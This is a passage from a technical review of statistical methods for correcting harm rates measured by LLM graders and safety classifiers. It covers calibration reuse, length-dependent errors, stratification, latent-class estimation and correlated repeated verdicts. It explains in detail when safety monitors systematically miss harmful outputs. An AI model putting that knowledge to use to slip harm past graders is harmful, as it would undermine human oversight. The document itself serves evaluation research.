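| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 |
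| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 |
| Law | Mistral Large | 0.14 | 0.18 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39 | 0.49 | +2.6 | −4.0 | −8.1 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 0.34 | 0.45 | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 |
| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37 | 0.43 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +2.9 |

In every row, shared calibration moved the estimate further from the true gap. In biology, Gemma 3 was the more accurate model, but the corrected results put it far behind, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Fiedler describes this as a sign reversal, but the raw labels already gave the gap the wrong sign. Shared calibration could not have corrected the sign, because it only divides the raw gap by J. It made the error 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4 31B.

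Calibrating each model separately removed the confident wrong answer, but the new estimates were still poor. For Mistral Large in biology, Rogan–Gladen estimated a gap of −0.2 points, with an interval from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ with the same labels got the direction right, but its estimate of +14.2 points was too high and its interval excluded the true gap. The PPI++ error may be due to chance in the single random split between calibration and test questions.

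PPI++ does not avoid the problem when the labels come from only one model. Fiedler shows that it is then unbiased only if λ = 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

Fiedler's check for equal J uses a confidence interval for the difference in J between models. An interval that excludes zero counts as a strong warning. The check works in biology, where both intervals exclude zero. In mathematics both intervals include zero, yet shared calibration produced false gaps that were statistically significant. For Mistral Large, shared calibration put Gemma 3's accuracy at 66.5% instead of 73.8%. The bias formula accounts for about 5.4 points of that 7.3-point difference.

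Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately is a better check. In engineering, Mistral Large's J didn't differ significantly between the models, but its specificity did, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5. Its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma 3, so it was more lenient towards that model, and both terms of the bias inflated the gap. In mathematics, its sensitivity also differed significantly between the models. This check would still have missed the false gap in mathematics when Gemma 4 31B was the grader, because neither of its error rates differed significantly.

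Fiedler's simulations separate the effects of a low J from those of a difference in J between two models. The true gap between the models was always 5 points. With J fixed at 0.3 for one model, the bias from shared calibration grew as J rose for the other. When the difference reached 0.3, the corrected gap had a larger bias than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. With the difference fixed at only 0.05, the intervals fell short of 95% coverage even at moderate values of J.

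These graders judged correctness, including the reasoning, while the reference label recorded only whether the final answer was right. A right answer reached by faulty reasoning could therefore count as a miss, and one model may have given more such answers than the other. The formula also applies when graders judge harm, but the size of these errors may be different.

### Errors that follow the output's length

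A grader's error rates can differ between two models even if it isn't told which model it is grading. In an invented example, a grader catches 90% of harmful short outputs and 40% of harmful long ones, and flags 2% of harmless outputs of either length. Half of the harmful outputs in the calibration set are long, so the measured sensitivity is 65%. Model A writes mostly long outputs and model B mostly short ones, and each model's true rate of harmful outputs is the same at both lengths.

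| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of long outputs | 80% | 20% |
| True rate | 30% | 25% |
| Observed rate | 16.4% | 21.5% |
| Corrected with the overall error rates | 22.9% | 31.0% |

Model A is more harmful, but it looks safer both before and after correction. This happens because the grader's sensitivity varies with output length and the models' harmful outputs differ in length. If either condition were missing, the correction would work.

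Ameur and colleagues study this problem for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps. The grader reads a trajectory, the record of an agent's actions and outputs, and decides whether the agent succeeded. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent trajectories with expert labels. In that analysis, sensitivity was lower on the longest third of trajectories than on the shortest third, falling from 0.84 to 0.18 for one grader, from 0.88 to 0.36 for GPT-4o, and from 0.88 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini.

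In the same analysis, correcting each agent's result with error rates from the other agents gave figures between 18.6 points too low and 9.7 points too high. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis. They note that it doesn't show length itself caused the fall. Long trajectories may come from harder tasks.

Their own evidence comes from a partly simulated benchmark with four agents. They gave the correction the exact average error rates of the calibration set, so the only systematic error left came from using those rates outside that set. The largest bias was still 24.5 points. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate 1.6% of the time, and the correction never recovered the full ranking of the agents in 250 runs. When they instead used the exact error rates for each kind of trajectory, the average error fell from 16.8 points to 1.8, and the intervals contained the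 true rate 93.9% of the time.

The benchmark's designers chose how much the error rates varied, so it shows how badly reusing error rates from another evaluation can fail, but not how often this happens. Ameur and colleagues say that tests on real agents with live graders are still needed.

Running the grader several times and taking the majority verdict can make the problem worse by widening the gap between its sensitivities on different kinds of output. If its sensitivity is 0.80 on short outputs and 0.40 on long ones, a majority of three independent verdicts has a sensitivity of about 0.90 on short outputs and 0.35 on long ones. This happens because repetition makes the grader more consistent, even where it is usually wrong.

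### Models, attacks and requests

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier, which grades outputs for harm, was right on 45% of outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 27B when harmful requests were sent unaltered. The audit balanced harmful and harmless outputs, so these accuracies correspond to J values of −0.10 and 0.16. The paper concludes that no attack is easy or hard to grade in general, because the difficulty depends on which model the attack targets.

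The 13-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The balanced data average about 137 outputs per combination of model and attack, so the gap is only about two standard errors. The researchers also picked it out from many comparisons. The levels apply only to outputs that another grader had already flagged. Still, accuracy averaged over graders also differed between attacks, and outputs from the smaller models were slightly harder to grade.

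Error rates also depend on the mix of requests. When the audit's researchers kept only the 41 of 100 requests that were easiest to grade, average accuracy rose from under 60% to 70%. This exaggerates the improvement, because they used the same labels to rank the requests and to measure accuracy. But OpenAI Moderation's misses in Wan and colleagues' data were also concentrated in one kind of request, misinformation. Error rates from a test set with many misinformation requests would overcorrect results from a test set with few.

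### The case for reusing error rates

Despite these failures, there are good reasons to reuse error rates. Human labels are expensive, and Lee and colleagues point out that teams collect calibration sets in advance, while new outputs keep arriving in batches with different true rates. In the last section's example, measuring a grader's sensitivity at a true rate of 5% took about 2,000 random labels. Calibrating the grader separately for ten models would take about 20,000 labels, but only about 2,000 if the models could share one set.

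Reusing error rates saves the most labeling for the safest models. If 1% of a model's outputs are actually harmful, calibrating the grader separately would take about 10,000 labels for each model, and a small evaluation may not contain enough harmful outputs to measure sensitivity. In that case, analysts have to use a sensitivity measured in another evaluation or leave the results uncorrected for harmful outputs the grader missed.

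When harm is rare, an error in the assumed sensitivity also distorts the corrected rate less than an error in the assumed false-positive rate. Suppose Llama Guard 3 grades a model whose true rate of harm is 2%, and the analyst corrects the result using Wan and colleagues' sensitivity of 0.94 and false-positive rate of 2%. If the grader's sensitivity on this model is actually 0.64, the corrected rate is about 1.3%. If only the false-positive rate differs, and is actually 4%, the corrected rate is 4.1%.

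As Fiedler points out, checking that a grader's error rates are stable across models requires labels from each model, so reuse saves less labelling. If a team can label a random sample of the target evaluation, it will usually do better to use those labels for an audit than to check borrowed error rates. Reuse is therefore most useful for published results whose outputs can no longer be labelled. In that case, the best evidence that the rates carry over is calibration data showing similar error rates across several similar models and attacks.

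### Correcting within strata

If the error rates vary with something the analyst can observe, such as length, the analyst can correct each kind of output separately. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing outputs into strata, estimating the error rates in each, and combining the corrected results:

θ = Σπₓ(pₓ − fₓ)/Jₓ.

Here πₓ is the share of the target's outputs in stratum x, and the other symbols are the observed rate, false-positive rate and Youden's J in that stratum. In the invented example, model A's observed rates are 28.4% for short outputs and 13.4% for long ones. The corrected rates are (0.284 − 0.02)/0.88 and (0.134 − 0.02)/0.38, which both equal 30%. The same calculation gives 25% for model B, so the ranking is right again.

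*Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors* describes its authors' earlier work with a depression questionnaire for mothers, which used only two strata, before and after birth. Using separate error rates for the two periods left almost no bias in the estimated prevalence of depression, while ignoring the difference caused considerable bias.

The method needs harmful and harmless calibration outputs in every stratum in the target, and the number of strata grows quickly as variables are added. Ameur and colleagues simulated 48 strata by combining four levels of length, four task families and three levels of tool use. They required at least five labels of each outcome in a stratum, and used overall error rates for strata with fewer.

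| Calibration labels | Share of target in strata with enough labels | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 points |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 points |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 points |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

A random audit of 12% of the target's trajectories had an average error of about 2 points throughout. Ameur and colleagues don't report how many labels that audit took, so the table doesn't show which method needs fewer labels.

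Stratification is harder still when harm is rare. If 5% of outputs are harmful, a stratum needs 100 random labels to contain five harmful outputs on average. With 4,800 labels spread evenly over 48 strata, more than 40% of the strata would contain fewer than five harmful outputs. Analysts can use fewer strata, or fit a regression in which the grader's error rates change smoothly with length. The regression needs fewer labels but gives a biased correction if the errors don't follow the assumed pattern.

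Error rates don't always have to be estimated separately for each stratum. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (*When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, 2023) simulated five situations and compared estimates that ignored errors, assumed the same error rates for everyone, or let error rates vary with a covariate (a recorded characteristic such as age). Letting error rates vary produced little bias in any situation, but the estimates varied more when the validation study had few people in some strata. Assuming the same error rates for everyone worked well whenever the covariate had the same distribution in the validation data and the target population. A simple random sample from the target population meets this condition, apart from chance differences.

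Error rates measured on two models together can give the correct combined rate but be useless for comparing the models. Wan and colleagues' calibration set contains equal numbers of responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3. Correcting OpenAI Moderation's results with error rates measured on the whole set gives estimates of −4.8% for Llama 2 and 14.0% for Llama 3, both far from the truth. The average of these estimates is 4.6%, which is exactly the true rate for the two models together.

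## Can the true rate be recovered with no reference labels at all?

Every correction so far has used human labels from at least one evaluation. Without any labels, an analyst can treat the true rate and the graders' error rates as unknowns and ask whether the data contain enough information to solve for them. The table shows whether they do for each kind of data. "Knowns" are the independent numbers that unlimited data would supply, and K is the number of evaluations.

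| Data | Knowns | Unknowns | Is θ identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One observed rate per evaluation, each from a different grader | K | 3K | No |
| One observed rate per evaluation, all from one grader | K | K + 2 | No |
| Observed rates from the same two graders in every evaluation | 2K | K + 4 | No, for any K |
| Two graders' labels on each output, one evaluation | 3 | 5 | No |
| Two graders' labels on each output, two evaluations with different true rates | 6 | 6 | Yes |
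| Three graders' labels on each output, one evaluation | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| N verdicts from one grader on each output | N | 3, or 4 if verdicts are correlated | From 3 independent verdicts, or almost always from 5 correlated ones |

Each "yes" assumes that the graders do better than chance and that their mistakes follow a particular pattern, usually conditional independence. The third row shows that having more knowns than unknowns isn't always enough to recover the true rate.

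### One observed rate per evaluation

Most published results fall in the first two rows. Each evaluation supplies one number, p, but has three unknowns: θ, Se and f. If all the evaluations share a grader with constant error rates, each new one adds one number and one unknown, its own θ, so there are always two more unknowns than numbers.

An observed rate of 30% fits any true rate from 0 to 100%:

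| True rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any value | 0.30 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.30 | any value |

Assuming that J is above zero doesn't help, because every row allows it.

A Bayesian model will still produce an estimate from such data, but the estimate comes almost entirely from its priors. Suppose the analyst's only constraint is that J is above zero, with all true rates equally likely and all permitted pairs of Se and f equally likely. Before seeing any data, the 95% interval for θ runs from 2.5% to 97.5%. If the grader then flags exactly 30% of an unlimited number of outputs, the interval runs from 2.2% to 95.0%. The data determine only p, so every combination of θ, Se and f that produces that p remains possible, weighted by its prior probability.

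Tighter priors give a tighter interval, but the added precision also comes from the priors. An analyst who is sure that Se is between 0.8 and 1 and f is below 0.1 will conclude that θ is between 22% and 38%. One who puts Se between 0.4 and 0.6, with the same f, will get 40% to 75%. These ranges don't overlap, and grading more outputs could not settle the disagreement. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* recommends using at least two tests because the answers from one depend on informative priors. *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies* (Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph, 2010) cites earlier findings that even an infinite sample is sometimes too small to estimate prevalence with a single imperfect test.

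A shared grader with constant error rates and a J above zero still ranks the models correctly on a yes-or-no criterion. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) prove that if graders treat their own outputs differently from everyone else's, two graders and four models are enough to recover the ranking. Neither result extends to scales with three or more levels. There, two sets of error rates can explain the same scores but imply opposite rankings, so average scores on a 1-to-5 harm scale may not even rank the models reliably.

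### Two graders and many observed rates

Suppose graders A and B each report an observed rate for each of ten evaluations. The true rates are not identifiable, even though there are 20 observed rates and only 14 unknowns (ten true rates and two error rates for each grader).

In evaluation k, the graders report f_A + J_Aθ_k and f_B + J_Bθ_k. Choose any numbers a and b, with b above zero, and make three replacements:

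θ_k → a + bθ_k, J → J/b, f → f − aJ/b.

The new observed rate is f − aJ/b + (J/b)(a + bθ_k) = f + Jθ_k, the same as before. An analyst can therefore rescale or shift all the true rates and adjust the graders' error rates to match, as long as every rate stays between 0 and 1. The table shows two explanations of the same six observed rates.

| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rates in three evaluations | 10%, 20%, 40% | 25%, 45%, 85% |
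| Grader A: Se and f | 0.85 and 0.05 | 0.43 and 0.03 |
| Grader B: Se and f | 0.80 and 0.10 | 0.43 and 0.08 |
| A's observed rates | 13%, 21%, 37% | 13%, 21%, 37% |
| B's observed rates | 17%, 24%, 38% | 17%, 24%, 38% |

In a plot of B's rates against A's, the points lie on a straight line with slope J_B/J_A = 0.875. The slope and intercept describe how one grader behaves relative to the other. The positions of the evaluations along the line show which have higher true rates, and that the gap in true rate between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second. The data don't show which point on the line corresponds to a true rate of zero, or how far apart on the line two evaluations would be if their true rates differed by one percentage point. A third grader would add ten more numbers but wouldn't narrow the possible values of a and b.

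Outputs known to be harmless or harmful would supply the missing information, but they are reference labels, because someone has to know which outputs are which. The share of known harmless outputs that a grader flags is its f, which fixes the zero of the scale and lets the analyst recover ratios of true rates. With f_A = 0.05, the first and third evaluations give (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.37 − 0.05) = 0.25, so the first true rate is a quarter of the third. The share of known harmful outputs that the grader flags is its Se, which together with f fixes the length of the scale. Using these outputs also assumes that the graders make mistakes at the same rates on them as in the evaluations.

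### What labels on each output add

If graders A and B label the same outputs and the analyst has both labels for each one, the analyst can calculate four proportions: outputs flagged by both, by A only, by B only and by neither. These proportions show how often the two graders flag the same outputs, which their separate observed rates don't. Because the four proportions sum to 1, only three of them are independent.

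The new information is the covariance, c, which is the share of outputs that both graders flag minus the product of their observed rates. To find what it depends on, let h be 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. Grader A flags an output with probability f_A + J_Ah and has an observed rate of f_A + J_Aθ, so on an output with a given h it departs from its average by J_A(h − θ) in expectation. Conditional independence means that A's mistakes say nothing about B's once h is fixed, so the two expected departures multiply. The variance of h is θ(1 − θ), so

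c = θ(1 − θ)J_AJ_B.

Two conditionally independent graders agree more often than chance only because they both respond to h.

This distinguishes the two explanations in the table. The first explanation implies that both graders flag 14% of outputs in the second evaluation, and the second explanation implies 8.5%.

Even so, two graders in one evaluation aren't enough to recover the true rate. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* counts three independent equations and five unknowns for two malaria tests. In the example, observed rates of 21% and 24% with a covariance of 0.0896 fit any true rate from 13% to 36%. That range is much narrower than 0 to 100%, but it would remain even with unlimited outputs.

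### Two graders in two populations

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, supplied the missing equations by applying both tests to two populations with different true rates and assuming that each test has the same error rates in both. The second population adds three equations but only one unknown, its true rate, so there are six equations and six unknowns.

The solution is easier to follow in terms of covariances than in their original formulas. Subtracting A's observed rates in the two populations gives J_A(θ₂ − θ₁), and B's rates give J_B(θ₂ − θ₁). Dividing each population's covariance by the product of these two differences cancels both J's:

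r₁ = θ₁(1 − θ₁)/(θ₂ − θ₁)², r₂ = θ₂(1 − θ₂)/(θ₂ − θ₁)².

Solving these for the true rates gives

θ₂ − θ₁ = 1/√[1 + 2(r₁ + r₂) + (r₂ − r₁)²],

θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 − (r₂ − r₁)(θ₂ − θ₁).

In the second and third evaluations of the example, the covariances are 0.0896 and 0.1344. A's observed rates differ by 0.16 and B's by 0.14, and dividing each covariance by the product of these differences gives r₁ = 4 and r₂ = 6. The square root is √25 = 5, so the true rates differ by 0.2 and sum to 0.6. They are therefore 20% and 40%, which rules out the second explanation. The sensitivities and false-positive rates then follow from the observed rates.

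Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 in a Missouri study of sanatorium patients. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine 3.1%. The Missouri researchers had also given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by laboratory culture. Among those patients, the Mantoux missed 3.0% of infections and the Tine 3.3%. This is good evidence that the method worked there, although the two groups' true infection rates were very far apart, which favors the method.

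The solution becomes less stable as the two true rates get closer, and it fails if they are equal because both differences are then zero. Wan and colleagues' responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 would be a poor choice because the true rates, by Wan and colleagues' labels, are 4.2% and 5.0%. The true rates would usually differ more between responses with and without an attack, but the graders' error rates might also differ between those two groups.

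*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) proposes using clustering to split the data in two when analysts have only one population. Whether this works depends on what separates the clusters. If the method divides outputs mainly by length, for example, a grader's error rates may differ between the two groups, and that difference would appear in the estimates as a difference in true rates.

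### Three graders in one population

A third grader removes the need for a second population. Three yes-or-no labels can form eight patterns, and because the proportions of these patterns sum to 1, seven of them are independent knowns. There are also seven unknowns, θ and two error rates for each grader. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, state that at least three graders are needed when nothing else is assumed about the error rates. Four graders provide 15 knowns for nine unknowns.

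The solution uses the three covariances and one further quantity, the third moment T. To calculate T, take each grader's label on an output (1 or 0), subtract that grader's observed rate, multiply the three results and average over all outputs. By the same reasoning as before, T is J₁J₂J₃ times the average of (h − θ)³. That average is θ(1 − θ)³ − (1 − θ)θ³, which simplifies to θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ). Writing v for θ(1 − θ),

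c₁₂ = vJ₁J₂, c₁₃ = vJ₁J₃, c₂₃ = vJ₂J₃, T = v(1 − 2θ)J₁J₂J₃.

Squaring T and dividing by the product of the covariances cancels every J and leaves (1 − 2θ)²/v. Since (1 − 2θ)² = 1 − 4v, this equals 1/v − 4, so

v = 1/[4 + T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃)].

For example, take θ = 0.2 and J values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The covariances are 0.0896, 0.0768 and 0.0672, and the third moment T is 0.032256. An analyst who knows only these four numbers can calculate T²/(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = 2.25 and v = 1/6.25 = 0.16. The equation θ(1 − θ) = 0.16 has two solutions, 0.2 and 0.8. T is positive, so if the graders are better than chance, θ is below one half and must be 0.2. Then J₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/(vc₂₃) = 0.64, which gives J₁ = 0.8, and the other two J values follow in the same way. Each false-positive rate is the grader's observed rate minus Jθ.

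Ameur and colleagues apply these equations within strata, as in the last section's stratified correction, so the graders' mistakes need to be conditionally independent only within each stratum.

Walter and Irwig apply the model to chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers. Three radiologists independently looked for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three reported it in 34 men, none reported it in 1,513, and they disagreed about the other 145. The model gives a true rate of 5.4%, with miss rates of 24%, 36% and 25% for the three radiologists. Treating the majority as correct would give a true rate of 4.5% and miss rates of only 15%, 25% and 16%. Majority voting makes the miss rates look lower here because each radiologist helps decide the standard they are measured against.

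The method loses little precision compared with perfect labels. Suppose the three graders in the calculated example have false-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 2%. With 500 outputs, the standard error of θ is about 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 points if every output had a perfect label and 4.0 points for 100 human labels alone. At a true rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.0 for perfect labels. So three decent graders seem to estimate the rate more precisely than 100 human labels, at almost no cost.

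All of this precision depends on conditional independence, which an analyst can hardly test with only three graders. A model with seven unknowns can usually fit seven knowns exactly, so a good fit is no evidence that the assumption holds. With four graders there are six more knowns than unknowns, which allows some check of the fit.

### Which class is the harmful one?

The other solution in the example, θ = 0.8, comes from label swapping. Replacing θ with 1 − θ and swapping each grader's sensitivity with its false-positive rate leaves every observed proportion the same. The data therefore fit 20% harmful outputs and three good graders exactly as well as 80% harmful outputs and three graders that are wrong more often than right.

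Assuming J is above zero for one grader removes the second solution, because positive covariances mean that every J has the same sign. This is a mild assumption for most graders. Without it, software can mix the two solutions. Cerullo, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests with an imperfect gold standard*, warn that a non-identifiable model may estimate a test's sensitivity as both 0.20 and 0.80. Averaging these would give 0.50, which neither solution supports. Erdfelder and Moshagen (2013), in *Conjoint measurement of disorder prevalence, test sensitivity, and test specificity*, make a similar criticism of a published model for a test and an imperfect reference. The model generally lacks global identifiability, meaning that more than one set of values fits the data. In some cases it also lacks local identifiability, so that values arbitrarily close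 to a solution fit equally well.

Choosing the sign of J doesn't determine what the classes mean. Models of this kind assume that all the graders measure the same hidden condition, and they find whichever condition best explains the graders' agreement. The AI model in the earlier example complied with 30 of 100 harmful requests and gave 12 harmful answers. If three graders detected compliance perfectly, the estimated rate would be 30% and the estimated error rate of each grader would be zero. If the criterion is plausible harm, the true rate is 12%, and nothing in the labels would indicate the mistake.

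Walter and Irwig describe a similar ambiguity in their results. The second radiologist had the highest estimated error rates, but he may have been applying a different diagnostic strategy, or the other two may have made the same mistakes as each other, which would have made him look worse. These possibilities are hard to tell apart without a reference label.

### Estimating the model

The formulas for three graders don't extend directly to more graders, to more than two classes, or to outputs that some graders skipped. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a general procedure, developed for medical records. According to Walter and Irwig, Dawid and Skene's data included five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery.

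The procedure begins with a guess at each output's probability of being harmful, such as the share of graders that flagged it, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate θ and every grader's error rates as if the probabilities were fractional reference labels. An output with a probability of 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a harmful output and 0.3 of a harmless one.
2. Use those estimates to recalculate each output's probability of being harmful from its pattern of labels.

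Dawid and Skene call the procedure slow but sure. Each round improves the fit or leaves it unchanged, and the analyst repeats the rounds until the estimates settle.

The recalculated probabilities give more weight to better graders. In the three-grader example, an output that only the first grader flagged has a 27% chance of being harmful, and one that only the second flagged has an 11% chance. An output that both flagged but the third passed has a 93% chance. The average of these probabilities over all outputs is 20%, which is the true rate. A majority vote would label 17.8% of outputs harmful.

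The procedure doesn't check whether the model is identifiable. If many solutions fit equally well, it returns one that depends on the initial guess. Running it from several starting points can reveal this dependence. A run that starts close to the mirror solution will usually end there, but starting from the graders' average opinion avoids it as long as most graders are better than chance.

### When enough equations are not enough

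A model can have at least as many knowns as unknowns and still not be identifiable. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010), in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing*, describe the opposite belief as common and credit the statistician Leo Goodman with disproving it in 1974. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, explain one of his examples, which has three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables, giving 14 unknowns and 15 knowns. The proportions that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many sets of values for the unknowns fit the same data. The cause is the same as in the rescaling argument, where ten evaluations gave 20 knowns for 14 unknowns but two of the unknowns could still vary freely.

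Goodman's example could arise in a safety evaluation if an analyst used four yes-or-no graders to sort outputs into refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers. The shares of the three classes would not be identifiable, even though there would be at least as many knowns as unknowns.

Allman and colleagues give a condition that guarantees a solution, based on a theorem that Joseph Kruskal published in the 1970s. With three graders and r hidden classes, each grader contributes either r or the number of labels it uses, whichever is smaller. If the three contributions add up to at least 2r + 2, almost all parameter values are identifiable, apart from label swapping. Three yes-or-no graders and two classes give 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, exactly the minimum. Three classes require 8, so three yes-or-no graders are not enough. Three graders that each choose among three labels reach 9, so asking every grader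 to distinguish refusals, harmless answers and harmful answers would meet the condition. Five yes-or-no graders would also be enough for three classes.

"Almost all" means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible parameter values. Allman and colleagues call this generic identifiability. With three graders and two classes, θ is not identifiable if it is 0 or 1, or if any grader has a J of zero. Such a grader provides no information and adds nothing to the covariances, which leaves only two useful graders.

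An analyst's data are unlikely to match an exception exactly but may well come close to one. OpenAI Moderation's J was only 0.23 in Wan and colleagues' data, and recent models often have true rates near zero. With a true rate of 1%, 500 outputs contain about five harmful ones, too few to estimate three sensitivities. The guarantee also requires the analyst to know the number of classes in advance.

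### Can one grader check itself?

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so a team with a single grader might run it several times on each output and treat the runs as separate graders. This would work if the runs were conditionally independent. With N runs, the analyst knows the share of outputs that received each number of flags from 0 to N. These N + 1 shares sum to 1, so they give N independent values. All the runs have the same Se and f, so the only unknowns are Se, f and the true rate, and three runs are enough to recover them, again apart from label swapping.

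However, repeated runs of the same grader tend to make the same errors. Suppose the HarmBench classifier always gives the same verdict on the same output. In the running example, it flags 28.4% of outputs, although half are harmful. Ten runs would flag that same 28.4% ten times and never flag the rest. From these verdicts, the independence model would estimate that the grader is perfect and the true rate is 28.4%.

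Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how strongly repeated verdicts depend on each other. Seven open-weight models decided whether 250 answers to reasoning questions agreed with a reference answer, using three prompts and ten runs for each answer. Among answers with the same human label, the correlation ρ between two runs was 0.50 to 0.93 on the half-correct part of the benchmark. N runs are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent runs, so the ten runs were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.8 even unlimited runs would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones.

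In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and part of the benchmark, the independence model's 95% interval missed the false-positive rate calculated from human labels. The independence model also underestimated the sum of the two error rates in every combination, by a median of 0.31.

Zhang and Martinez propose a model that allows for the correlation. Each output has its own probability q of being flagged, which follows a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The average of q is Se for positive outputs and f for negative ones, and a single ρ describes how much q varies within each class. Zhang and Martinez prove that four runs are not enough to recover the four unknowns (the true rate, Se, f and ρ), because for a sizeable range of values a second solution fits equally well. Five runs identify almost all values, but if ρ is 1, no number of runs is enough.

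On the half-correct part of the benchmark, this model's 95% intervals contained the true rate and the false-positive rate in about 90% of combinations. The intervals for the false-positive rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they barely narrowed it down. The estimate of the true rate was off by 2.7 points on average when J was above 0.8, and by 33.5 points when J was below 0.2. So the model works best with good graders, which need the least correction, and an analyst without labels doesn't know whether the grader is good.

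Running the grader repeatedly shows how q varies across outputs, but not which outputs are harmful. Suppose 30% of outputs have a 90% chance of a flag on each run, and the other 70% have a 10% chance. The harmful outputs may be exactly the first group, in which case θ is 30% and f is 0.10. But if a third of the first group are harmless outputs that the grader regularly mistakes for harmful ones, θ is 20% and f is 0.20. Both cases produce the same distribution of counts, however many times the grader runs. Zhang and Martinez's beta-binomial model chooses between such cases by assuming a shape for q within each class, but the data give no reason to expect consistent mistakes to follow that shape.

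In their simulations, the model corrected little of the grader's error when the grader's opinions were stable, even if the assumed shape was exactly right. The true rate was 30%, and the grader's errors raised the observed rate to 37.5%. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, the model's average estimate was 28.4%. At a correlation of 0.75 it was 35.3%, and at 0.90 it was 38.2%, no better than the uncorrected result of a single run. Many of the correlations they measured in real graders were in this higher range.

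Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, also finds that consistency statistics computed without reference labels can fail to reveal grading errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short answers against ten-item checklists. An internal-consistency coefficient was 0.522 when computed from its verdicts and 0.523 when computed from error-free labels, even though Claude had wrongly accepted 10.4% of the items missing from the answers. In simulations with a fixed rate of grading error, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. Zhu notes that agreement between repeated runs under one prompt measures the randomness in how the model generates its verdict. Varying the prompt's wording would show whether the verdicts depend on it, but would not reveal errors that the grader makes under every wording.

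## What can be concluded when graders share mistakes or labels are missing?

The three-grader solution requires the graders' mistakes to be conditionally independent, and often they are not. Two graders built on the same model, or trained on similar labels, may both miss harm in fictional stories or both flag refusals that repeat the request. Their mistakes then tend to coincide among outputs with the same true label, which is called conditional dependence. A latent class model treats the true label as a hidden class and infers it from the graders' agreement, so shared mistakes make the graders look more accurate than they are.

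### The extra covariance

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, describe the dependence between two tests with two numbers. Let ξ be the covariance between graders A and B among harmful outputs, and ε their covariance among harmless ones. The covariance over all outputs is then

c = θ(1 − θ)J_AJ_B + θξ + (1 − θ)ε.

The first term is from the last section, and the other two come from shared mistakes. Without reference labels, an analyst sees only the total. ξ and ε can also be negative. If A mostly catches malware and B mostly catches misinformation, B tends to catch what A misses.

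Take the last section's three graders, with J values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, false-positive rates of 5%, 10% and 2%, and a true rate of 20%. If they were independent, the first two would both miss 3% of harmful outputs and both flag 0.5% of harmless ones. Suppose instead that they both miss 9% (ξ = 0.06), both flag 2.5% (ε = 0.02), or do both. The independence formulas then give these results:

| | Truth | Shared misses | Shared false alarms | Both |
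|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 18.1% | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| J, grader 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| J, grader 2 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| J, grader 3 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

When the first two graders share misses, the formulas count some of those harmful outputs as harmless. The estimated rate falls, and both graders look more sensitive than they are. The third grader made no shared mistakes but looks worse, because some of its correct flags count as false alarms. In the last column, the two effects nearly cancel in the estimated rate but not in the J values.

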